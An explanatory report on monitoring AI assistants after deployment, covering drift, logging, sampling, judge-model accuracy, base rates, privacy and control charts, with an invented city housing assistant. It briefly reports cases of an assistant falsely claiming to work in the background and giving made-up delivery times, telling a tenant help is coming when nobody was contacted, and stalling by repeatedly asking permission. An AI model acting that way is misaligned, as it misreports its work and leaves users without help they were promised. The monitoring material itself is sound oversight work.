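# Monitoring how an AI assistant behaves after deployment: drift, dependency, unexplained escalations and what to do about them

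## What changes after an AI assistant goes live

An AI assistant is a computer service that answers people in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce text one small piece at a time. Companies and public bodies use assistants to answer customers, guide people through official rules, write notes for staff and carry out small tasks such as booking an appointment.

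Organisations normally test an assistant before they release it. Monitoring after deployment means measuring the assistant while real people use it, so that someone notices if it starts to do its job differently or to do harm. Some of this work, such as tracking speed, uptime and cost, is the same as for any website. This report covers conduct, meaning what the assistant says and does towards people, because an assistant that always replies within a second can still give tenants the wrong notice period.

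Drift is a change in behaviour away from an agreed starting point, whatever its cause. The starting point may be a baseline (measurements from a period the organisation judged acceptable) or a role description (the written statement of what the assistant is for, what it may do and what it must leave to people). Not every difference counts as drift. Brennan and Cheong (2026) point out in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* that a warm assistant should answer a grieving person differently from someone planning a trip. They want the assistant to keep giving the same kind of response to the same kind of situation.

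### The layers of an assistant, and who controls each

The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers users an assistant based on it. One company can do both. The EU's AI Act uses slightly different terms. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under their own authority. Under these definitions, a city that commissions an assistant and runs it under the city's name may be both.

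The model is only one layer of what a user meets.

| Layer | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The program that produces each reply | The developer trains, updates and retires it; the deployer chooses which one to use |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | The deployer, within rules that the developer sets |
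| Memory | Earlier messages and, in some products, notes kept between sessions | The deployer; users can sometimes clear part of it |
| Retrieved documents | Pages that a search step finds and adds to the user's question | Whoever publishes the pages; the deployer picks the collection |
| Tools | Functions such as looking up a case or booking a visit | The deployer and the owners of the connected systems |
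| Safety filters | Checks that can block a question or a reply | The developer, the cloud host or the deployer |
| Servers | The machines that run everything above | Usually a cloud company |

Some instructions to a model take priority over others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which developers and users can change many defaults but cannot override a smaller set of hard rules. Anthropic has a comparable arrangement for its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith name three parties whose wishes the model should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Users rank lowest and, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), cannot inspect or modify the instructions above their own.

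*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates three meanings of "memory": what training has fixed in the model, what is in the current conversation, and what a product keeps in outside storage. A deployer can empty the storage but cannot remove a fact from the model.

The British government's GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance, is a well-documented case. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of the version piloted in October 2025, Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon Web Services hosted it, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the software connecting the parts. The searchable collection held about 100,000 GOV.UK pages. One check rejected any question containing a phone number, email address or card number, and a second pass through a language model screened each draft reply before the user received it. GDS did not train the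 model and monitored it for changes from outside. The collection took in each page when an editor published or updated it, so a civil servant who has never heard of GOV.UK Chat can change its answers by rewriting a page.

*LAAF* (2026) identifies four groups in the chain around a deployed model (providers, integrators, deployers and overseers) and concludes that none of them has a complete view of the system's behaviour or risk. Users know best what they will use the assistant for, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes, but they may not know about faults that people further up the chain have already found.

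### Why tests before release do not settle later conduct

An AI assistant can answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance. Passing a test once therefore doesn't guarantee that it would pass again. Tests can also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that handles 50,000 conversations a week will produce about five cases every week.

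Real users also differ from test users. The GOV.UK Chat pilot admitted at most 2,000 people for four weeks. In May 2026 the government opened the tool to everyone on the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). Not all of them will use it, but a group that large will ask questions that no pilot contained. OpenAI says that real use of its own models has a long tail of edge cases that appear only at scale. The Government Digital Service evidently expected this, because *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists live monitoring as one of three parts of the team's evaluation, alongside automated tests and expert reading of conversation logs.

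A good result in one set-up is weak evidence of how even the same model will behave in another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both where a person took part in every step and where the system worked largely alone, but the form of the failure depended on the set-up. In one case the user could close the window, while in another the user learned of a deleted database only afterwards. Incident databases collect what journalists notice, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. They do show that an assistant given a new tool needs to be tested again with that tool.

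A test script may last a few exchanges, whereas a person with a complicated problem can go on for an hour. A test also describes the assistant only on the day it is run, and it is hard to say how quickly the results go out of date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) gives one estimate from live use. It studied a voice-and-video assistant that conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. The paper estimates that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the assistant's current reliability had grown as large as the biggest shift seen around any logged update. The paper calls this figure imprecise because it rests on a few sudden jumps, and it would be unwise to apply it to another service. Still, it gives deployers reason to worry about relying on last year's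 test.

### Four sources of drift

When a measurement of conduct moves, there are four places to look. The remedies differ so much that a wrong diagnosis can waste months.

The system itself may have changed, sometimes because the deployer changed it and has a record, but often because the model's vendor did. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that companies update hosted models without always publishing a list of changes. It gives the example of a travel assistant that recommends non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, then occasionally stops doing so after a quiet update, with no error message. The firm in the interview study used models under fixed version names, but a vendor can alter what it serves under an unchanged name. Reliability did change between the three updates the firm had logged, though Zhang and Esposito could not say whether the vendor was responsible. Deployers usually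 check for such changes by putting a fixed set of test prompts to the live assistant on a schedule. Because the prompts stay the same, users cannot be the reason for any shift in the answers.

The users may have changed while the assistant stayed the same. Between March and May, software and engineering roles went from 17% to 27% of the firm's interviews. Critical failures, such as a dropped session, rose that spring from 2.8% of interviews to a peak of 6.3%, and the new mix of candidates may explain part of that rise. The way to check is to compare the same type of question across months, such as this month's repair questions with last month's, rather than comparing overall monthly averages.

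A change in behaviour may come from the length of the conversation. The model produces each reply from text that includes the earlier messages, so its fiftieth answer draws on very different material than its first. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of voice assistants for older adults, about one assistant turn in ten counted as drift across 449 sessions. In sessions on physical wellness, the share rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% a little past the middle; in sessions on social wellness, it never passed 11%. Length may not be the whole cause, since the middle of an exercise session also differs in content from its opening. *ContextEcho* (2026) also found sizeable drift in 17 of 23 models during long coding sessions, and compressing the earlier conversation, which software does to save space, did not reliably remove it. On its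 help page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the UK government advises people to clear their chats before starting a new subject because the answers will be more accurate. A deployer can check for this kind of drift by comparing early and late replies within the same conversations.

A change in measurement can also affect the scores. Two of the reviewers in the interview study scored the same batches of recordings 0.79 standard deviations apart, a large gap. The stricter one joined in May, and the raw average went almost flat. After Zhang and Esposito corrected for who had done the scoring, they found that reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the five months. A manager reading the raw average would have concluded that nothing had improved. The same problem can arise when a judge model (a language model that reads and scores conversations) replaces or joins the human reviewers,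 or when the judge is updated, since a new version is in effect a new reviewer. Teams can check for this by having the old and new scorers rate the same conversations.

These sources can overlap, and at least three did in the interview study. The better scores and the harsher reviewer came at the same time, and their effects nearly cancelled out.

### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

The broadest survey of this field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column are for a public-service assistant and do not come from NIST.

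| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Answers about rent rules remain correct |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Replies arrive promptly on a busy Monday |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Users understand what the assistant cannot do |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A stranger cannot extract another person's file |
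| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | The service deletes records when the law requires it |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No group of residents gets consistently worse help |

Conduct falls mostly under functionality and human factors, with some of it under compliance. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners lack trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods, and that people often do not know what to measure. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature and produced a longer list of problems than the other categories, which they think "could signal" that researchers have neglected the topic. That is an inference from counting remarks, and their literature search stopped in June 2025, but it fits the list of gaps they collected, which includes how people change their own behaviour as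 they get used to an assistant.

One workshop participant made a more practical complaint, that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The remark comes from a note-taker's record and doesn't show how common the problem is. But an organisation can buy a dashboard in an afternoon without deciding who has the authority to switch the assistant off.

### An invented example: the housing assistant

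Consider a city housing department whose tenant assistant handles 50,000 conversations a week. The department, its assistant and all its figures are invented. An outside developer supplies the model and a cloud company runs it. The department writes the system prompt, chooses the documents and connects the tools. Its role description has three parts:

- The assistant is there to answer tenants' questions about rent, repairs, applications and tenancy rules from the department's own guidance.
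- It may log a repair, book an inspection, look up the status of a case and write a summary of the conversation for a housing officer.
- It must leave to people all decisions about who gets a home, arrears and eviction, all legal advice, and any matter in which someone may be in danger.

The department watches seven signals, which are measurable signs that the assistant's behavior may have changed or may be harming someone. A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that anything is wrong. With the workshop complaint in mind, the department has recorded who looks into each signal first and what that person may do.

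- Changes in the service: the answers to the fixed test prompts shift, whether or not anyone has logged an update.
- Departure from the assigned role: the assistant starts coaching a tenant on how to argue an eviction case.
- Dependency across sessions: a tenant who talks to the assistant every night has stopped returning a support worker's calls (the nightly use alone would not be dependency).
- Failed deletion or refusal: a tenant asks the department to delete a conversation, or turns down an inspection, and the record or the booking stays in place.
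- Disputed summaries: a tenant objects that the summary in the case file contains a threat to withhold rent which the tenant never made.
- Unapproved high-stakes use: officers begin to rank families for emergency housing by reading the assistant's summaries, a use that nobody approved.
- Unexplained escalations: the assistant passes a case to the duty officer or the police for no reason that anyone can reconstruct, fails to pass on one that it should have, or tells a tenant that help is coming when it has contacted nobody.

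## Turning live conversations into measurements

To say that 0.15% of last week's conversations contained a certain fault, someone has to record the conversations, choose which ones to examine, label them and divide one count by another. A mistake at any of these steps changes the figure, and analysts can rarely repair a gap in the records afterwards.

### What to record

The invented housing department keeps more than the transcript of each conversation, because the transcript alone is not enough to investigate a complaint. Suppose a tenant complains that the assistant promised an inspection and nobody came. The transcript shows the promise, but not whether the assistant called the booking tool, whether the tool returned an error, or whether someone had edited the system prompt the day before.

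| Record | Why the department needs it |
|---|---|
| Date, model version and system prompt version | To match a change in conduct with a change in the system |
| Retrieved documents, with their dates | To tell a bad answer from a bad source page |
| Tools called, and what each returned | To check whether the assistant did what it told the tenant |
| Memory read or written | To find out whether an old note shaped a new answer |
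| User reports and staff corrections | To find faults that no automatic check looks for |
| A code that stands in for the tenant's name | To count people as well as conversations |

Some of these records start with the developer, some with the cloud company and some in the department's own case system. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops named this fragmented logging as a barrier. A simple remedy is for every component to write the same conversation number in its own log, so that staff can join the records later.

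Monitoring teams also need to log the versions of their measuring tools, because a new version of the judge can change the scores even when the assistant's behavior has not changed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Every run stores the sampled items, the labels a language model gave them, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy used to produce those labels. Pinterest measures posts, but the same statistics apply to conversations.

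### Choosing which conversations to examine

A judge model could read all 50,000 of the department's weekly conversations, but the people who have to check its work could not, so the department needs a sample.

In a random sample, every conversation is equally likely to be chosen, so the share with faults is a fair estimate of the share across all the conversations sampled from. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled users' messages from ChatGPT traffic this way and reported rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 turns. Such a rate applies only to the kinds of traffic included in the sampling. They excluded Temporary Chats, business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If the housing department also excluded conversations with attachments, it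 would miss many of the tenants who send photographs of mould.

Like tests before release, random samples are poor at finding rare faults. If 75 of the 50,000 conversations contain a fault, a random sample of 1,000 will include only one or two of them on average. Even very large samples contain few cases of rarer faults. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002%. Applied to the whole sample, that rate gives about five conversations, which is too few to show whether the problem is growing.

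Risk-weighted sampling finds more cases for the same effort. Suppose a cheap automatic score puts 2,000 of the department's 50,000 conversations in a high-risk pile, and that pile contains 60 of the 75 true cases. If staff read 500 conversations from each pile, they will find about 15 cases, compared with one or two in a simple random sample of 1,000. But 15 in 1,000 is 1.5%, ten times the true rate, so staff have to weight each case by the number of conversations it represents, which is four in the high-risk pile and 96 in the other. In most weeks they will find no cases in the sample from the larger pile and will estimate a total of about 60. About one week in seven they will find one there, and the estimate will jump to around 156. The average over many weeks is right, but a manager should not conclude much from a single jump.

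At Pinterest, weighting by risk raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample six- to elevenfold. The risk score only affects which items the system examines and never serves as the label, and every item keeps some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues also found in a simulation that weighting too heavily towards risky items made the uncertainty range almost three times as wide as it was under moderate weighting.

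Complaints are a third source of evidence, and the department should read every one, but they don't show how often problems occur. One participant in the NIST workshop said that automated requests for feedback tend to draw answers only from unhappy users. Complaints can also miss harms because the user is pleased with the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Similarly, if the assistant wrongly assures a tenant that they can stop paying rent, the tenant may be pleased with the answer until they receive an arrears letter.

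Finding the rarest harms requires a deliberate search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of work by Williams and colleagues, gives the limit of their method as one case in 200,000 messages. Searching for particular words, following up complaints and trying to provoke the fault in tests can all turn up rarer cases. The department should count these cases separately from the random sample.

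### Labels, and how far judge models agree with people

Classifiers, judge models and human reviewers usually work in sequence, because the cheapest labeller is rarely the best. Sharma and colleagues began with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out those it classified as irrelevant to the study, such as purely technical tasks. A larger model then rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so roughly a tenth never reached the larger model.

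They report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Overall accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.85% of the department's conversations but would miss all 75 cases.

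Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two labellers agree on a share *a* of the items, and chance alone would make them agree on a share *c*, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Three papers from 2026 compare judges with people on quite different tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA*, both judged whether a reply contained one specified kind of undesirable conduct. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, they judged what happened to a model's claim after the user disputed it. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, they judged whether the assistant had completed the user's task in conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

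| Study | Kappa between two people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | 0.25 | 0.29 with one person, 0.12 with the other |

The judges did well where people agreed with each other and badly where they disagreed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found the same pattern with five people labelling each turn. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On those items, the judge scored 0.93 for yes-or-no answers but 0.63 on a graded scale.

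Some of this disagreement comes from how the question is posed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the two people differed mainly over conversations with no task, such as a user typing "Hi" and the assistant offering help. A "no task" label would probably have prevented many of those disputes. Likewise, if two housing officers can't agree on what counts as legal advice, the department needs to define it more clearly before looking for a better judge.

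Good agreement on the questions asked does not help find faults that those questions don't cover. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated test conversations to study a deployed assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch the automatic check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human readers found. In a batch of 100 conversations it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. It was better at faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than at faults that depended on earlier messages, such as losing track of what was in the customer's basket.

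The judge model had often detected the trouble. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the contents of the basket. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use the scores, because the company had set it to fail only when the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The exact catch rate from one small company's system won't transfer, but the housing department can avoid the same mistake by giving its judge a category for each of the seven signals and another for anything else, and having an officer read the notes in that last category.

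### OpenAI's search for faults that nobody had listed

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more open-ended search of ChatGPT conversations. The search starts from falling user sentiment, on the theory that people react when an assistant fails them, even if they don't complain. OpenAI's judge models look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged. They then check whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, quote the evidence, group similar problems and score each problem's severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe).

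Conversations with falling sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one conversation, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited hours for work it could not do. In another, it ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. A judge that read one reply at a time would probably not have flagged this repetition.

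Stronger models were better judges when OpenAI compared o1, o3 and GPT-5 on a test set that human experts had rated for severity. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' ratings and best balanced finding real problems with avoiding false alarms, mostly because it missed fewer real problems. All three models are now old, so a current judge may well do better.

The doubling is useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't show how common violations are. Suppose sentiment falls in 5% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Someone who read only the conversations where sentiment fell would find no violation in 98% of them and would miss about nine-tenths of all violations. Sentiment also falls for good reasons, as when a tenant learns that an eviction notice is valid. Monitoring sentiment can also miss harm to other people. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch",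 the judges caught one possible scam, a request to polish a message asking someone for a gift card, only because they read the distress in the message as the user's own.

The study also doesn't show how many of the judges' flags in live use are false. OpenAI deliberately gave the test set a higher share of problem cases than real traffic has, and a judge that does well on such a set can still raise mostly false alarms when problems are rare. The live conversations also came only from users whose settings allowed their use.

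### Why most flags can be false

The base rate is the share of all conversations that actually contain what a classifier is meant to detect. In the invented department it is 0.15%, or 75 of 50,000 conversations. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

| | True cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 499 | 567 |
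| Not flagged | 7 | 49,426 | 49,433 |
| Total | 75 | 49,925 | 50,000 |

Only 68 of the 567 flags, or 12%, are correct. The classifier rarely mislabels a conversation, but with 49,925 negative conversations and only 75 true cases, its false alarms still outnumber its correct flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the base rate is 0.1%, even a labeller with a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% is wrong in about half of its flags.

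The share of conversations flagged is also a bad estimate of the true rate. Here it is 1.13%, more than seven times too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out the relation. If θ is the true rate, *r* the share of true cases that the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the expected flagged share is

*p* = θ*r* + (1 − θ)*f*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the error pushes the measured rate up when true cases are rare and down when they are common. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

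θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the department's figures this returns 0.15%, as it should. But it works only if the department knows *f* very precisely. If the department assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% and the real rate is 1.1%, the corrected estimate is 131 cases instead of 75. If the real rate is 0.9%, the estimate is 19. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations to estimate *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the correction can't recover the true rate when a check flags nothing, as in the coffee study.

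For a harm this rare, having people read the flags is more practical. At five minutes each, 567 flags take about 47 hours, more than one full-time job. A second judge can reduce the number of flags people have to read. If it kept 90% of the real cases and removed 90% of the false alarms, about 111 flags would remain and 55% of them would be real, but seven more real cases would be missed. The two judges may make the same mistakes, so the gain could be smaller.

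Reading flagged conversations doesn't reveal the cases that the classifier missed. The department can estimate how many it misses by running it on old conversations in which staff have already confirmed the fault, provided that staff didn't find them all with the same classifier. The department should also be suspicious of sudden rises. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that anything has changed.

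### From labels to weekly rates

The department now has to decide whether to divide the 75 cases by conversations or by users. Suppose the week's 50,000 conversations came from 20,000 tenants. The rate per conversation is 0.15% however the cases are spread among the tenants. If each case happened to a different tenant, the fault affected 0.375% of tenants. If 15 tenants had five cases each, it affected only 0.075%, but those 15 people may be in serious trouble. The department should publish both the rate per conversation, which shows how often the assistant goes wrong, and the rate per user, which shows how many people it affects.

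Rates from different organisations often use different units. OpenAI counts turns, Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and Pinterest counts views. A fault that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 turns could affect up to 350 of every 100,000 conversations if each conversation had ten turns. Anyone comparing two published figures has to check the unit first, then which users and conversations each publisher left out.

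### Privacy and the loss of detail

The department has to link each tenant's conversations over time to count people, and someone has to read the conversations to check the labels. Tenants tell a housing assistant about debt, illness and violent partners, and many would not expect an analyst to see what they said.

Anthropic turns live conversations into measurements with a tool called Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each. The tool tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar free-text answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The tool then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Analysts see the tallies and descriptions but never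 the conversations. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, this limit also applies to Anthropic employees who use the tool.

Preventing researchers from reading conversations protects people's privacy but makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could open them to check. The groups had tested their questions on the public WildChat dataset, but its users chat more casually than Claude's, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it suspected the wording was at fault.

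The descriptions also tend to make things sound worse than they are. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small. Ordinary legal guidance can end up in a cluster called "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" answer, calculate rates from fixed categories, and use the clusters only to understand what those categories contain.

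Some detail cannot be recovered. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations, the department's 75 cases would go unreported if they split evenly into five kinds of 15. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow one person's growing reliance on Claude from week to week. Aggregation also does not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that its summaries could still leak personal details.

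A public body can't work from aggregates alone, because it must be able to answer a tenant who says the assistant got their case wrong. The invented department shows most of its staff only weekly totals. Two trained reviewers may open a flagged conversation, with names and addresses masked, and the system records who opened it and why. The department deletes transcripts after six months unless a complaint is open. This limits how much a leak could expose, but if a tenant first complains after the transcript is deleted, nobody can check what the assistant wrote.

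## Telling a real change from noise

Once the invented housing department has a weekly rate for each of its seven signals, it has to decide which rises and falls to investigate. Suppose the assistant refused to help in 4% of conversations during a period the department judged acceptable. At that rate, a weekly sample of 2,000 conversations will contain 80 refusals on average, but there may be 73 one week and 91 the next without any change in the assistant or its users. Staff who investigated every rise would spend most of their time on random variation, but if they waited for an unmistakable rise, the assistant might turn away more tenants than usual for months before they acted.

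### Baselines and control limits

A control chart is a graph of a rate over time with two horizontal lines, the control limits, that mark how far chance alone is likely to move it. Factories have used such charts for about a century, and hospitals use them to follow infections and deaths. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, give the general formula: the baseline average plus or minus three times σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the plotted figure when nothing has changed. For a share of conversations this becomes

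*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the baseline rate and *n* is the number of conversations sampled that week. With a rate of 4% and 2,000 conversations, σ is 0.44 percentage points and the limits are about 2.7% and 5.3%. A rate below the lower limit deserves attention too, because an assistant that suddenly refuses less often may have started to give the legal advice that its role description forbids.

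The limits depend on a good baseline. Anhøj and colleagues warn that limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points, which for a weekly rate means about five months of data. A new service has to work with provisional limits until then. Officers also need to read some of the baseline conversations, because an assistant that gives the wrong notice period every week would still have a stable error rate. If the department adopts a new baseline, it should keep the old one on the chart, because refusals could rise slowly for years and still look normal against a baseline that is reset every quarter.

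The limits should also widen when the sample is small. At a Danish clinic for children with diabetes, the average blood-sugar measure rose above the upper limit in April 2020, the first month of lockdown. Far fewer children than usual had come in, and when Anhøj and colleagues adjusted the limits for that, the average was within them. In a holiday week with only 500 sampled conversations, the department's limits would be 1.4% and 6.6%, so a refusal rate of 6% would be no cause for concern.

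Very large samples have the opposite problem. If a judge model read all 50,000 conversations, the formula would put the limits at 3.7% and 4.3%, and more questions about boilers in a cold week might push the rate past them. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a remedy, which is to multiply σ by a factor estimated from the actual variation between successive points. If the department's weekly rates vary three times as much as the formula predicts, the limits become 3.2% and 4.8%.

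### Small changes

Control charts detect large jumps well but are slow to detect small shifts. If the refusal rate rose from 4% to 5%, the measured rate would have about a one-in-four chance of crossing the upper limit each week, so the department would wait about four weeks on average to detect the change. If it rose to 4.5%, the average wait would be about 25 weeks, with 250 more refusals every week across the whole service.

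A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations instead of judging each week alone. *To Compare Time-Weighted Graphs to Evaluate the Inclination of the Acetabular Component*, a study of hip replacements, gives the formula for detecting a rise:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *K*)

Here *C*ₜ is the running total after week *t*, *x*ₜ is that week's rate, *μ*₀ is the baseline and *K* is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, *H*. The usual settings are half of σ for *K* and four or five times σ for *H*. For the refusal rate, with *H* at five times σ, that makes *K* about 0.22 percentage points and *H* about 2.2. A run of invented weeks shows how the total grows:

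| Week | Refusal rate | Rate minus 4.22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | +0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 4.3% | +0.08 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4.9% | +0.68 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 4.4% | +0.18 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 4.7% | +0.48 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 4.2% | −0.02 | 1.78 |
| 7 | 4.8% | +0.58 | 2.36 |

No week comes near 5.3%, but the total passes 2.2 in week 7. On average, this chart would detect a rise to 4.5% in eight or nine weeks instead of 25, with no more false alarms than the control chart. A second total, built the same way, can detect falls.

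The "max(0, …)" in the formula stops the total from going below zero. Without it, a long spell of good results builds up credit that can hide a later spell of bad ones, as Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) explain for charts of surgeons' results in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. They also note that people without statistical training find cumulative-sum charts hard to read, so the department could show managers the ordinary control chart and mark on it the weeks in which the cumulative sum raised an alarm.

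### Rare faults

The fault from the previous section, which occurs in 0.15% of conversations, turns up about three times in a weekly sample of 2,000. If its rate doubled to 0.30%, the sample would contain about six, and chance can easily turn three into six. To compare one period with another, the department needs roughly

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations in each, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 2.8 comes from two common choices: a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). For a rise from 0.15% to 0.30%, the answer is about 15,600 conversations in each period, or nearly eight weeks of sampling before the change and eight after it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes a similar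 calculation for published safety tests. Telling a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and some well-known tests contain only a handful of questions.

A cumulative sum that updates after every conversation can be faster. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe one for German hospitals, where regulators compared yearly averages with a target and could take up to a year and a half to respond to a problem. Each outcome adds a weight to the total:

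- log(*c*ₐ/*c*₀) if the fault occurs
- log((1 − *c*ₐ)/(1 − *c*₀)) if it does not

Here *c*₀ is the baseline rate and *c*ₐ is the lowest rate the organisation considers unacceptable. With the department's rates of 0.15% and 0.30%, each fault adds 0.693 to the total and each sound conversation subtracts 0.0015, so about 460 sound conversations cancel one fault. The total keeps falling back to zero at the baseline rate, when a fault occurs every 667 conversations on average, but climbs at the doubled rate, when one occurs every 333. With a limit of 5, the chart would detect the doubling after about 7,500 conversations on average, just under four weeks, and raise a false alarm about once in four years.

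Part of the saving comes from treating the baseline as known. If the true baseline is 0.20%, the chart will raise false alarms far more often. The calculation also assumes that people confirm each fault, since most automatic flags for something this rare are wrong.

To set the limit, Hubig and colleagues simulate many runs in which the baseline rate holds, record the highest total in each, and choose a limit that only a small share of the runs exceed, such as 1%. In their simulations of hospitals that treated only seven relevant patients a year, most charts raised no alarm within the year even when care had become much worse. A separate chart for tenants who write in a rarely used language could also have too few cases to detect a change, so somebody should read those conversations instead.

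### The cost of watching many signals

*Sense and sensibility* (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018) gives the chance that a point falls outside three-sigma limits when nothing has changed as 0.0027, or one point in 370. The department checks seven signals every week, or 364 checks a year, so it should expect about one false alarm a year. With two-sigma limits, the chance per check is about 4.6%, and the same signals would produce about 17 false alarms a year. Splitting every signal by five languages would produce about five a year even with three-sigma limits. These figures treat the signals as independent. If several tend to move together, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they arrive in clusters that are easy to mistake for a crisis.

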